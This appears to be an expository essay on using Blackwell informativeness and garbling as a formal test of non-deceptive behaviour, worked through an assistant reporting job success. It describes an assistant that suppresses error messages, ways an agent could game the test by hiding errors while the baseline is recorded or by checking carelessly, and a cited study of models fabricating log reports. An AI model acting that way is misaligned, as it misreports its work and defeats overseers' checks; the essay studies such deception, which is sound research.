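# Blackwell informativeness as a test of non-deceptive behaviour

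## What is the informativeness test, and why would anyone want it?

The informativeness test is a candidate criterion for non-deceptive behaviour. An agent passes if its behaviour is at least as informative about some fact an observer cares about as honest or default behaviour would have been. "Informative" has an exact meaning here, which the statistician David Blackwell set out in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). If the agent passes, an observer who knows how the agent behaves will on average decide at least as well as with the honest behaviour, whatever the observer's prior beliefs and goals.

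### An assistant that reports on a job

Suppose a software assistant runs a job on a remote machine. The job is equally likely to succeed or fail. A person who cannot see the machine gets one word from the assistant, "ok" or "error". The assistant is the *agent* and the person is the *observer*. The *state* is the fact the observer is unsure of, in this case whether the job succeeded or failed. The two words are *signals*. A signal can be anything the observer sees that may depend on the state, such as an action or a log entry.

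The assistant's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do, and the rule may involve chance. For the observer, a policy can be summarized as a table giving the probability of each signal in each state. Statisticians call such a table an *experiment*, and economists often call it an information structure. When the only signals are "ok" and "error", the table only needs to list the probability of "ok" in each state, since the two probabilities sum to 1.

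| Reporter | "ok" after success | "ok" after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppressing | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reversed | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Alarm | 1 | 0.5 |

The baseline reporter is the honest one. It gets one job in five wrong because its check of the machine is imperfect, but honesty does not require a perfect check. The suppressing reporter is the baseline with half of its error messages replaced by "ok". After a failure, the baseline prints "ok" with probability 0.2 and "error" with probability 0.8, so the suppressing reporter prints "ok" with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The reversed reporter prints whichever word the baseline would not have printed. The alarm reporter never prints "error" after a success, so its error messages are completely reliable, but it prints "ok" after half of the failures.

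Before any word arrives the observer has a *prior*, the probability they give to each state, here one half for success. After the word arrives they have a *posterior*, which Bayes' rule supplies: take the probability of the state together with the signal, and divide by the total probability of the signal. For the baseline reporter,

P(success | "ok") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

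The same calculation for "error" gives a probability of success of 0.2. An observer with a different prior would reach different probabilities from the same experiment. For example, someone who was 90% sure of success beforehand would be about 97% sure after "ok" and still about 69% sure after "error".

The observer's beliefs matter because the observer acts on them. A *decision problem* is a set of options together with a payoff for each option in each state. Suppose the observer can use the job's output or run the job again. Using the output has a payoff of 1 if the job succeeded and −2 if it failed, while rerunning has a payoff of 0 either way. With no report, using the output has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the observer reruns and gets 0. With the baseline reporter, "ok" raises the expected payoff of using the output to 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and "error" lowers it to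 −1.4. The observer therefore uses the output after "ok" and reruns after "error". Since "ok" arrives half the time, the baseline's reports raise the observer's expected payoff from 0 to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

### The test

Fix a *baseline policy*, the honest or default behaviour. Write P(s | θ) for the probability that the agent's actual policy produces signal s in state θ, and P₀(t | θ) for the probability that the baseline policy produces signal t. The agent passes the informativeness test if there is a table of probabilities G(t | s), whose entries add up to 1 for each s, such that

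P₀(t | θ) = Σₛ G(t | s) P(s | θ), for every signal t and every state θ.

In words, someone who sees only the agent's signals, and not the state, could generate the baseline's signals from them, adding randomness if needed. G cannot depend on θ, because it could then ignore the agent's signals and produce the baseline's directly from the state, so the condition would always hold. When such a G exists, the baseline's experiment is a *garbling* of the agent's, and the agent's experiment is *at least as informative* as the baseline's. This relation is also called "Blackwell dominance".

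What connects this to anybody's interests is Blackwell's theorem. Let p(θ) be an observer's prior and u(a, θ) the payoff from option a in state θ. An observer who makes the best use of an experiment P can expect

V(P) = Σₛ maxₐ Σ_θ p(θ) P(s | θ) u(a, θ).

By Blackwell's theorem, a suitable garbling G exists exactly when V(P) ≥ V(P₀) for every prior and every decision problem. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a teaching text, defines "at least as informative" by this condition on V and treats the existence of G as an equivalent condition.

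An agent therefore fails the test if even one observer loses. The suppressing reporter prints "ok" three quarters of the time, and after "ok" the probability of success is only 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. Using the output then has an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The observer with the decision problem above will therefore rerun the job whatever the assistant prints, so the value of the reports to this observer falls from 0.2 to zero and the suppressing reporter fails.

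The guarantee for an agent that passes covers every prior and every goal, but only for observers who update by Bayes' rule, choose the option with the highest expected payoff, and know the agent's policy. It also requires that nobody else changes their behaviour because of what the observer has learned. The assumption that the observer knows the policy matters a great deal. The reversed reporter passes, even though most people would call it a liar, because an observer who knows that its words are swapped can swap them back.

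The guarantee also holds only on average. The baseline reporter passes the test because any policy passes when compared with itself, but it still prints "ok" after one failure in five, and an observer who acts on one of those reports loses 2. Because the test compares a policy with the baseline, a poor baseline makes it easy to pass.

### Why demand something of every observer?

Formal definitions of deception usually score how an agent's behaviour affects one listener's beliefs or choices. In the LessWrong post *formalizing deception 1*, for example, a police officer, Alice, must convict a suspect, Bob, or let him go. She wants to convict him if he is guilty and release him if he is innocent. An onlooker, Judy, shares Alice's goal and knows both whether Bob is guilty and how each of his actions will affect Alice. The post counts a set of observations as deceptive if Judy would rather Alice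 made her decision without it.

The definition is attractive because it needs no theory of Bob's motives and picks out the observations that push Alice towards the wrong decision, which is what she has reason to care about. But whether an observation counts as deceptive depends on how Alice decides. If she maps evidence to verdicts at random, the post notes, then observations are classed as deceptive at random too. An innocent and truthful Bob may have to admit that he was the last person seen with the victim, and if that pushes Alice towards convicting him, the definition counts his admission as deceptive. It would not count an invented alibi as deceptive if Alice believed it.

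Judy's rule penalizes honest reporters for a similar reason. Suppose the job has failed and the baseline reporter prints "ok" by mistake. The observer uses the output and loses 2, but without the message would have rerun the job and lost nothing. Judy would delete the message, so it counts as deceptive under the rule. The informativeness test evaluates the whole table the message came from, rather than that one message.

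AI researchers have built more elaborate versions of the one-listener approach. In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) measure deception by the listener's regret. The speaker deceives if the listener would have expected a better outcome by acting on prior beliefs, with no contact with the speaker. This measure requires specifying how the listener interprets the speaker, and in the running example the verdict depends on that choice. A *face-value observer* reads signals as if the baseline policy had produced them. When the suppressing reporter says "ok", this observer puts the chance of success at 0.8, when it is really 0.6, and uses the output. That loses 0.2 on average each time and happens on three quarters of all jobs, for an average loss of 0.15 per job. Ignoring the assistant would give 0, so the assistant counts as deceptive. An observer who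 knows the suppressing policy reruns every job and gets 0, the same as with no contact, so the assistant counts as neutral. The assistant behaves identically in both cases, and it fails the informativeness test whichever observer reads its messages.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, score "belief misalignment", meaning how far a listener's beliefs are from the truth after a conversation. When they need a formal listener, they assume a naive one, who takes any stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε for some small ε. If ε is 0.01, a listener who hears "ok" from the honest baseline reporter becomes 99% sure that the job succeeded, although the report warrants only 80%. When the job has failed, some of the misalignment comes from the assistant's error and some from overconfidence that the modeller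 built into the listener.

Another post, *a criteron for deception*, defines deception using the speaker's own model of the listener. Alice deceives Bob with a statement if she expects it to leave him more surprised than he would otherwise be to learn the truth as she understands it. This definition covers misleading statements that are literally true and excludes honest mistakes. But a speaker with a bad enough model of the audience can mislead everyone without counting as deceptive.

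The one-listener measures are still useful because people judge deception largely by its effect on a trusting listener, which these measures capture. In the 2024 study, 50 people rated the deceptiveness of exchanges in three settings. A score combining the listener's regret over beliefs and over outcomes correlated with their ratings at 0.70 for a house sale, 0.48 for small talk between colleagues and 0.37 for nutrition advice. The correlation for ratings from the language model GPT-4 was never above 0.19. Abdulhai and colleagues also openly defend the use of a naive listener, arguing that people mostly do not suspect deception, so even an incorrect model may support reasonable inferences. In the 2025 study, belief misalignment tracked human judgments better than the four other measures tested.

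The case for the informativeness test is strongest when nobody knows who the listener will be. An engineer deciding whether to rerun a job, an auditor counting failures and a second program waiting for the output may all read the same report. They have different priors and different stakes, so a score computed for one of them is weak evidence about the others. The test covers all of them without estimating what any of them believes. But it replaces a detailed model of one listener with the assumption that every listener knows the policy and reasons perfectly, and for many real audiences that assumption is less realistic than the model.

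The test also captures one part of what people mean by deception. According to the 2025 paper by Abdulhai and colleagues, philosophers disagree about whether deceiving someone requires intent, and about whether it includes keeping a person from a true belief as well as planting a false one. The informativeness test doesn't depend on intent, and it concerns keeping someone from a true belief. An observer who knows the suppressing policy and sees "ok" puts the chance of success at 60%, and across many such messages 60% of the jobs will have succeeded. The observer holds no false belief, but has learned less than they would have under the baseline.

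### Where the test comes from

The mathematics comes from Blackwell's work in statistics, which did not address deception. His 1951 paper built on a way of comparing experiments that Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman had suggested. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the equivalence and removed the restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

The closest published use of Blackwell informativeness for AI behaviour is in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They study an AI assistant that shares a person's goals and can affect what the person sees, and they use the garbling relation to define when the assistant interferes with the person's observations. They compare the assistant's behaviour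 with any otherwise equivalent behaviour that would have been more informative, whereas the informativeness test uses a fixed honest baseline. They chose the word "interference" over "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs and is only less certain.

Nobody appears to have published the full test under any name. The closest match is in the economic theory of persuasion, which studies how a sender designs signals to influence a receiver. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) includes a version with "informativeness constraints", where disclosure rules set a minimum for how informative the sender's signals must be. This minimum plays the role of a baseline policy. The paper compares signals only by the average state they lead the receiver to expect, which is generally a weaker requirement than Blackwell's ordering. With just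 two states, as in the job example, that average determines the whole posterior, so the two comparisons coincide.

Other related work uses the Blackwell ordering for different purposes. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) models institutional opacity as a garbled public signal, and explicitly distinguishes this opacity from misreporting and lying. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveys a proposal to apply the ordering to what an AI system knows about the world, which leaves open what the system lets anyone else find out. A related idea in AI safety is non-obstruction, which holds that switching an AI on should leave people no less able to achieve any of a wide range of goals. Like the informativeness test, it covers many goals, but it considers everything the AI does to a person's prospects, including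 its effect on their information.

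## Why does garbling decide whether every observer is at least as well off?

The garbling condition settles whether any observer could lose, even though it contains no prior, options or payoffs. If garbling one set of reports produces a second set, an observer with the first can garble it and then do whatever they would have done with the second, so they are at least as well off. The converse is harder to prove. If no garbling of the first set produces the second, then the second is worth strictly more in some decision problem, and the proof shows how to build that problem.

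### The equivalent conditions

Let P and Q be two experiments about the same states, with finitely many states and signals. Write each as a matrix with one row per state and one column per signal. The entries are probabilities and each row adds up to 1, which makes the matrix *row-stochastic*. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, and Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, prove versions of Blackwell's theorem, by which the following conditions are equivalent:

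1. In every decision problem and under every prior, an observer can expect at least as high a payoff with P as with Q.
2. There is a row-stochastic matrix K such that PK = Q.
3. Any pattern of choices that an observer can produce with Q, they can also produce with P. A pattern of choices is a table giving the probability of each option in each state.
4. Under every prior, the posteriors from P are a *mean-preserving spread* of the posteriors from Q. This means that one can get P's distribution of posteriors by starting with Q's and moving each posterior at random, in such a way that it stays where it was on average.

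K is the garbling table G written as a matrix, with one row for each signal of P. In the informativeness test, P comes from the agent and Q from the baseline.

In 1951 Blackwell proved that if one experiment is a garbling of another, every observer does at least as well with the ungarbled one, but he could prove the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for finite experiments, as Blackwell acknowledged when he published his own proof in 1953.

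### What suppression does to beliefs

The suppressing reporter is a garbling of the baseline by construction, so here P is the baseline and Q is the suppressing reporter. The matrix K records what happens to each baseline message:

| Baseline message | becomes "ok" | becomes "error" |
|---|---|---|
| "ok" | 1 | 0 |
| "error" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the baseline's table by K gives "ok" a probability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 after a success and 0.6 after a failure. These are the suppressing reporter's probabilities, so PK = Q.

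With success and failure equally likely beforehand, the posteriors are as follows:

| Reporter | Signal | Probability of signal | Probability of success after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "ok" | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Baseline | "error" | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Suppressing | "ok" | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Suppressing | "error" | 0.25 | 0.2 |

For each reporter, the posteriors average to the prior of 0.5, as posteriors always do. When the suppressing reporter prints "ok", the baseline would have printed "ok" two thirds of the time and "error" one third of the time. Separating these cases splits the posterior of 0.6 into 0.8 with probability 2/3 and 0.2 with probability 1/3, which still average 0.6. The posterior after "error" stays at 0.2, so the baseline's posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of the suppressing reporter's. In general, as Börgers shows, the probability that signal t of Q came from signal s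 of P is the probability of s times K(s, t), divided by the probability of t.

Now suppose the observer has to guess whether the job succeeded. In both cases they guess "success" after "ok" and "failure" after "error". They are right with probability 0.8 with the baseline, and with probability 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.65 with the suppressing reporter.

Spreading out the posteriors never lowers an observer's expected payoff, because the best available payoff is a *convex* function of belief. Each option's expected payoff is a straight line in the probability of success, and an observer who always takes the best option gets the upper edge of these lines, which can only bend upwards. The average of a convex function over scattered beliefs is at least its value at their mean (Jensen's inequality). Measures of uncertainty such as entropy are concave, so spreading out the posteriors never raises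 their average. The average entropy after the report is 0.72 bits with the baseline and 0.91 bits with the suppressing reporter. But no single measure of spread can replace the Blackwell ordering. Liang points out that variance ranks every pair of experiments, while the Blackwell ordering leaves some pairs unranked.

### Copying the other observer's choices

The proof that garbling protects everyone is an argument from imitation. Suppose PK = Q, and take any observer who sees Q's signals and picks option a with probability δ(a | t) after signal t. An observer who sees P's signals can copy them. After seeing s, they draw an artificial signal t with probability K(s, t) and then pick an option using δ. In state θ they pick option a with probability

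Σₛ Σₜ P(s | θ) K(s, t) δ(a | t) = Σₜ Q(t | θ) δ(a | t).

The right-hand side is the other observer's probability of picking a in that state. The two observers therefore make each choice with the same probability in every state, so they have the same expected payoff whatever the prior and the payoffs. So P is worth at least as much as Q, and it may be worth more, since the imitator can switch to a better strategy if there is one.

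In the running example, a person who receives the baseline's messages could toss a coin at every "error" and treat heads as "ok". They would then do exactly as well as someone who relies on the suppressing reporter. They can do this because K does not depend on the state.

### Building the observer who loses

For the converse, suppose that no row-stochastic K turns P into Q. Liang takes the following argument from de Oliveira.

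Collect every experiment that one could make by garbling P into Q's signals, that is, all the matrices PK. This set is convex: tossing a coin to decide which of two garblings to apply is itself a garbling, so any mixture of two members is also a member. The set is also closed and bounded, and by assumption Q lies outside it. The separating hyperplane theorem then guarantees a flat surface with Q on one side and the whole set on the other. Written out, there are numbers v(t, θ), one for each signal of Q in each state, such that for every K

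Σ v(t, θ) Q(t | θ) > Σ v(t, θ) (PK)(t | θ),

where both sums run over all signals t and states θ.

We can treat these numbers as payoffs. Suppose an observer has one option for each signal of Q, option t has payoff v(t, θ) in state θ, and all n states are equally likely. With Q, the observer can choose option t after seeing signal t, for an expected payoff of the left-hand side divided by n. With P, they need a rule for choosing an option after each signal. Any such rule is a row-stochastic matrix K, whose rows give the probabilities of choosing each option after each signal of P. Its expected payoff is the right-hand side divided by n, which is smaller for every K. This observer is strictly better off with Q, so not every observer is at least as well off with P.

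The informativeness test asks whether the baseline is a garbling of the suppressing reporter, so P is now the suppressing reporter and Q is the baseline. The suppressing reporter's "ok" is 1.5 times as likely after a success as after a failure, and its "error" is 0.25 times as likely. Garbling can only mix these messages, so no resulting message can be more than 1.5 times as likely after a success as after a failure. If x and y are the probabilities of the new "ok" after success and after failure, then x − 1.5y is at most 0 for every garbling. For the baseline it is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the line x = 1.5y separates the baseline from every garbling of the suppressing reporter.

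As a decision problem, this line describes an observer who gains 1 by using the output of a successful job, loses 1.5 by using the output of a failed one, and gets 0 by rerunning. The baseline's reports are worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to this observer, and the suppressing reporter's are worth nothing. Many other lines would also show the difference, including the one for the observer who loses 2 by using the output of a failed job. If an observer gains 1 from a success and loses c from a failure, they use the output when the probability of success is at least c / (1 + c). Suppression makes every observer with c between 0.25 and 4 worse off, because their thresholds lie between the baseline's two posteriors, 0.2 and 0.8. Observers outside that range would ignore the baseline's messages, so suppression doesn't affect them.

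Börgers gives another proof of the hard direction, which shows why the result is surprising. If P is at least as good as Q in every decision problem, then for each problem some garbling of P does at least as well as Q. That garbling could differ from problem to problem, but the theorem requires a single K that works for all of them. Börgers sets up a zero-sum game in which one player picks the losses attached to each signal and state, and the other picks K. In equilibrium, the second player has a K for which PK does at least as well as Q under every choice of losses. Therefore no entry of PK can exceed the matching entry of Q, and since the rows of both matrices add up to 1, PK equals Q.

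Blackwell's ranking of experiments can be defined equivalently by payoffs or by added noise, but not every ranking can. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) studies when other orderings of posterior beliefs also have these two equivalent definitions.

### Checking for a garbling

Checking the condition means looking for a matrix K with non-negative entries and rows that each add up to 1, such that PK = Q. These requirements are linear in the entries of K, so deciding whether such a K exists is a linear programming problem. If P has m signals, Q has k signals and there are n states, the program has mk unknowns, one for each entry of K, and at most m + nk equations. The job example has four unknowns and six equations, some of them redundant.

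Tu and Lai (2014), in *On the Simulatability Condition in Key Generation Over a Non-authenticated Public Channel*, solved the same mathematical problem for cryptography. They asked whether an eavesdropper could process her observations so that the result looks statistically like a legitimate user's messages. They showed that linear programming can answer this in polynomial time and find a transition matrix for that processing when one exists.

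Their proof relies on Farkas' lemma, which is useful here for another reason. When the equations for K have no solution, the lemma supplies numbers v(t, θ) and w(s) with

w(s) ≥ Σ_θ P(s | θ) v(t, θ) for every s and t, and Σₛ w(s) < Σ v(t, θ) Q(t | θ).

If the payoffs are v and the states are equally likely, then w(s) is, up to the constant factor n, an upper limit on what an observer can gain after signal s. The inequalities therefore describe a decision problem in which Q is worth more than P. The check produces either the garbling or an example of an observer who is worse off with P.

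A general numerical search also works, though it needs a tolerance for treating small distances as zero. QuantEcon searches for the K that brings PK as close as possible to Q. For a pair of experiments, one with three signals and one with two, the remaining distance was about 0.000000005 in the direction where a garbling exists and 0.14 in the other.

K must be non-negative. The equations for getting from the suppressing reporter back to the baseline have exactly one solution, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 2). Each row adds up to 1, but nobody can turn an "error" into an "ok" with probability −1. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal, 2025) gives a three-state example of the same kind. It also considers an observer who sees the whole distribution of signals and judges each option by its worst expected payoff over the state distributions consistent with that distribution. For this observer,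 P is always at least as good as Q exactly when some matrix, possibly with negative entries, turns P into Q.

In the job example, if a share r of jobs succeed, the suppressing reporter prints "ok" on a share 0.6 + 0.3r of all jobs in the long run. An auditor who knows this share exactly can work out r, just as they could with the baseline. In that limit, the suppression leaves the auditor no worse off, but it harms the engineer who must decide about one job.

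### A shortcut for two states

When there are two states and P has only two signals, we can check for a garbling without matrix algebra. Let a and b be the probabilities of success after P's two signals, with a < b. Then Q is a garbling of P exactly when every posterior from Q lies between a and b. Blackwell gave this rule in 1951 for the case where Q also has two signals.

If Q is a garbling of P, each signal of Q pools some of P's signals, so its posterior is an average of P's posteriors, a and b, and cannot lie outside the range between them.

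For the other direction, suppose signal t of Q has probability β(t) and posterior q(t) between a and b. Then q(t) is a weighted average of the two, with weight λ(t) = (q(t) − a) / (b − a) on b. Posteriors from both experiments average out to the same prior, so the sum of β(t)λ(t) over all t must equal the probability of P's higher signal, α. One can then set

K(high, t) = β(t)λ(t) / α and K(low, t) = β(t)(1 − λ(t)) / (1 − α).

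These entries are non-negative and each row adds up to 1. Averaged over P's two signals, t occurs with probability β(t), and the probability of success given t is λ(t)b + (1 − λ(t))a = q(t), as required.

In the running example, the baseline's posteriors are 0.2 and 0.8, and the suppressing reporter's are 0.2 and 0.6. The baseline's range contains both of the suppressing reporter's posteriors, but 0.8 lies outside the suppressing reporter's range, so that reporter fails the test. The reversed reporter has the same posteriors as the baseline and passes. It and the baseline are garblings of each other, which is why *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) calls the relation a preorder, since relabelling the signals gives a different experiment that ranks equally. The alarm reporter's posteriors are 0 and 2/3, so it also fails because 0.8 lies outside its range. But the baseline's range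 does not contain 0, so the ordering does not rank the alarm reporter against the baseline.

The shortcut fails when P has more than two signals. A reporter might reveal the true state on one job in ten and print "unknown" on the rest. Its posteriors are 0, 0.5 and 1, a range that contains the baseline's. But an observer who has to guess the state is right only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of the time, compared with 80% for the baseline, because the extreme posteriors are too rare. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) studies a looser relation in which one may first reweight P's signals, by the same factors in every state, and then garble them. Under that relation this reporter beats the baseline, because one can multiply the weight of its revealing signals by ten and drop "unknown". An actual observer can't do this, since most jobs would still come back as "unknown".

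For a threshold z between 0 and 1, the shortfall is how far the posterior falls below z, or zero if the posterior is above z. With two states and any number of signals, P is at least as informative as Q exactly when P's average shortfall is at least as large as Q's at every z. At z = 0.5, the average shortfall is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the baseline, but only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for the reporter that mostly prints "unknown".

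This works because each threshold corresponds to a choice between two options, such as using the output or rerunning. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) explains that any convex function made of straight pieces is a straight line plus a combination of these shortfall functions, and that such functions can approximate any continuous convex function. So with two states, an experiment that is at least as good in every two-option problem is at least as good in every problem.

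### More than two states

*Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) extends the range shortcut to more states. Liu takes one state as a reference and, for each signal, divides its probability in every other state by its probability in the reference state. With n states, this gives n − 1 likelihood ratios, so each signal becomes a point in n − 1 dimensions.

If P has exactly n signals and their points do not all lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension, the points are the corners of a *simplex*, which is a line segment for two states, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Every point in the space is a weighted combination of the corners for exactly one set of weights that add up to 1, called the point's *barycentric coordinates*. These are all non-negative when the point is inside the simplex, and at least one is negative when it is outside. Liu proves that P is at least as informative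 as Q exactly when every signal of Q has non-negative coordinates in P's simplex. Q may have any finite number of signals, but all signals must have positive probability in the reference state.

The coordinates also give the garbling. If λ(s, t) is the weight of P's signal s in the point for Q's signal t, and θ₀ is the reference state, then

K(s, t) = Q(t | θ₀) λ(s, t) / P(s | θ₀).

With failure as the reference state, the baseline's "ok" and "error" have ratios of 4 and 0.25, and the suppressing reporter's "ok" has a ratio of 1.5. Since 1.5 is one third of the way from 0.25 to 4, the weight on the baseline's "ok" is 1/3. This gives K("ok", "ok") = 0.6 × (1/3) / 0.2 = 1, as before.

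Three states allow complications that cannot arise with two. In an example adapted from Liu, a job can succeed, crash or produce corrupted output. A monitor recognizes each kind of fault with some probability, and otherwise prints a random word: "ok" with probability 0.1, "crash" with 0.45 or "corrupt" with 0.45. After a success it always prints a random word. Monitor A recognizes 40% of crashes and 80% of corrupted outputs, while monitor B recognizes 39% and 10%. B is not a garbling of A, even though A is better at detecting both faults.

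B is not a garbling of A. A's word "crash" is 1.49 times as likely after a crash as after a success, and 0.2 times as likely after corruption as after a success. For B's "crash" the ratios are 1.48 and 0.9, so it is nearly as good evidence of a crash but hardly counts against corruption. The point for B's "crash" has coordinates of about 0.99, 0.39 and −0.38 in A's triangle, and the negative coordinate means it lies outside the triangle.

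An observer who wants to rerun the job after either fault can benefit from this. Suppose the three states are equally likely, and rerunning gains 2 after a crash, gains 1 after corruption and loses 3 after a success, while leaving the job alone gains 0. This observer can expect to gain 0.128 per job with monitor B but only 0.053 with monitor A. An agent could therefore improve on the baseline for each fault separately and still fail the informativeness test.

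Liu's criterion also applies when P has fewer signals than states, provided that Q's points lie in the flat subspace that P's points span. When P has more signals than states, the coordinates are no longer unique, so we have to go back to linear programming.

### Why the prior drops out, and what "on average" means

The equation PK = Q contains no prior, so the verdict cannot depend on one. This is because the prior and the payoffs enter an observer's calculation only as the product p(θ)u(a, θ), so changing the prior has the same effect as rescaling the payoffs in each state. For example, an observer who is 90% sure of success, gains 1 by using good output and loses 2 by using bad output makes the same choices as an observer with even odds who gains 1.8 and loses 0.4. Since the theorem already covers all payoffs, covering all priors adds no further condition. Checking every decision problem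 under one prior is enough, as long as that prior gives every state a positive probability (Liang; QuantEcon).

This observer loses nothing from the suppression, because even after the baseline's "error" they would be about 69% sure of success, which is enough for them to use the output. But other observers with the same prior and more to lose from bad output would decide against using it after an "error", so the suppression makes them worse off.

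The payoff in the theorem is an expected value, averaged over all the signals that might arrive, so an observer can still do better on a single job with the less informative reporter. The suppressing reporter changes "error" to "ok" on 25% of jobs, and someone guessing the state then changes their guess from "failure" to "success". This makes a right guess wrong on 20% of all jobs, but corrects a wrong guess on 5%, where the baseline's "error" was a mistake. Accuracy therefore falls by 15 percentage points, from 0.8 to 0.65.

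An agent that passes the test can still mislead an observer on a job where the baseline would have been right. Suppose the agent's check of the machine is right 90% of the time in each state, and the baseline's is right 80% of the time. The agent passes because its posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9 enclose the baseline's. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the agent is wrong and the baseline right on 8% of jobs. This never happens if the agent errs only where the baseline would also have erred. The agent's and baseline's tables are the same in both cases because, as Liang stresses, a garbling relation does not determine how the two signals occur together.

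For the same reason, passing the test does not make the baseline's report redundant. Börgers treats redundancy as a separate property. Suppose the agent and the baseline make mistakes independently, and success and failure are equally likely beforehand. An observer who hears "ok" from the agent is then 90% sure of success. Also hearing the baseline's report would raise that to 97% if it agreed and lower it to 69% if it disagreed.

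## Informative about what, and compared with which baseline?

Two people can apply the informativeness test to the same assistant and reach opposite verdicts, because each has to choose a baseline policy and the states that the signals should be informative about.

### Four possible baselines

The four reporters fare very differently against four baseline policies:

| Baseline policy | Reporters that pass |
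|---|---|
| Silence | all four |
| Honest report of a check that is right 80% of the time | baseline, reversed |
| Written rule: print "error" only after confirming a failure, which is possible for half of failures | alarm |
| Full disclosure | none |

A silent policy gives the same signal in every state. If it is the baseline, every policy passes the test, because anyone can reproduce that constant signal by ignoring the agent's signals. The test then guarantees only that an observer who knows the policy does no worse than with no report.

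Under full disclosure, the baseline policy always prints the true state. If an agent sometimes sends the same signal in two different states, no garbling can turn that signal into the right answer every time, so only agents whose signals always identify the state can pass. All such agents do pass, because a signal that fully reveals the state is at least as informative as every other signal. Strack and Yang (2023) take this result of Blackwell's as their starting point in *Privacy Preserving Signals*. This baseline protects observers against any gap in their information. But even the honest baseline reporter fails the test because its check is imperfect, so a failure could mean either that an assistant is hiding information or that it doesn't have it.

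With an honest but error-prone baseline, the agent only has to give the observer the information an honest agent would have had. This baseline is difficult to apply because somebody has to estimate how often the honest agent would have been wrong.

A default policy written down in advance protects people who have arranged their work around it. Under the rule in the table, "error" means certain failure. An operator who cancels a customer's order only on proof of failure can rely on the alarm reporter but never gets that proof from the baseline reporter. The baseline reporter therefore fails the test even though it is honest. The test also passes an assistant that follows a bad rule exactly.

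A garbling of a garbling is itself a garbling, so an agent that passes against one baseline also passes against any garbling of it. Replacing a baseline with a more informative one can therefore turn passes into fails but never the reverse.

### When the agent can influence the baseline

An agent trying to pass the test benefits from a less informative baseline. Suppose an engineer estimates the baseline by recording what the assistant prints during a trial month. If the assistant already hides half of its error messages that month, the baseline will omit them too, so the assistant can keep hiding them and still pass.

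This can happen without any plan to fool the engineer, as long as the agent's honesty depends on what it expects a grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares models that believe the grader rewards task completion while the leadership demands honesty with models that believe the reverse. The researchers measured how often the models broke an explicit promise and how often they fabricated reports in a log-keeping task. A checkpoint from early in reinforcement learning behaved much the same under both beliefs, but a late one was much more willing to deceive when it believed that the grader rewarded task completion. A baseline recorded from such a model under that belief would already contain the fabrication that the test should catch.

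An agent can also weaken an honest baseline by checking carelessly or not at all. Suppose the baseline policy is "honestly report the result of your check", and the assistant decides how careful the check is. If the check is right only 60% of the time in each state, the honest report leads to posteriors of 0.4 and 0.6. Both lie within the suppressing reporter's range of 0.2 to 0.6, so the suppressing reporter now passes. If the assistant checks nothing, it has no result to report, and the baseline becomes silence.

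The remedy for both problems is to set the baseline before the agent acts and to include in it how carefully the agent checks. But a table set in advance may be wrong for jobs that nobody foresaw.

### When the agent knows other people's secrets

A demanding baseline can require an agent to reveal information it should keep confidential. Suppose half of all jobs process medical records, and which jobs do so is confidential. Jobs with medical records fail 75% of the time and the others fail 25% of the time, so half of all jobs still succeed. An "error" from the baseline reporter then raises the probability that the job involved medical records from 50% to 65%, even though the message doesn't mention them.

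Strack and Yang call a signal *privacy-preserving* if it never changes the probability of any protected fact. In this example, that means each message must be equally common for both kinds of job. The most informative report of this kind uses three messages:

- "Failed", after a third of the failures with medical records and all the other failures.
- "Succeeded", after all the successes with medical records and a third of the other successes.
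- "Unclear", after everything else.

For each kind of job, the assistant prints "failed" 25% of the time, "succeeded" 25% of the time and "unclear" 50% of the time. An observer guessing whether the job succeeded is right on 75% of jobs. Strack and Yang prove that when the fact of interest has only two possible values, one privacy-preserving report is at least as informative about it as any other, so no privacy-preserving assistant can get the observer above 75%. The baseline reporter gets the observer to 80%, so every assistant that keeps the secret completely must fail the test against it.

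Even this report protects the secret only as long as the observer learns nothing else. Someone who sees "unclear" and later finds out that the job failed will know that it involved medical records.

When the fact of interest can take more than two values, there is generally no single best privacy-preserving report. "Tell people as much as confidentiality allows" then doesn't define a single baseline, so someone has to decide which observers matter most.

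Xu and Zhao (2025), in *Privacy Structure and Blackwell Frontier*, study looser privacy rules, under which a signal may change the odds between two private facts by at most a factor of e^ε, for some chosen ε. This family includes differential privacy, which the US Census Bureau uses. The baseline reporter's "error" changes the odds of medical records from 1 to about 1.86, so a rule with ε = 0.62 would barely allow it. Xu and Zhao show that no other permitted signal is strictly more informative than a given permitted signal if and only if each of the given signal's posteriors is an extreme point of the set of posteriors the rule permits.

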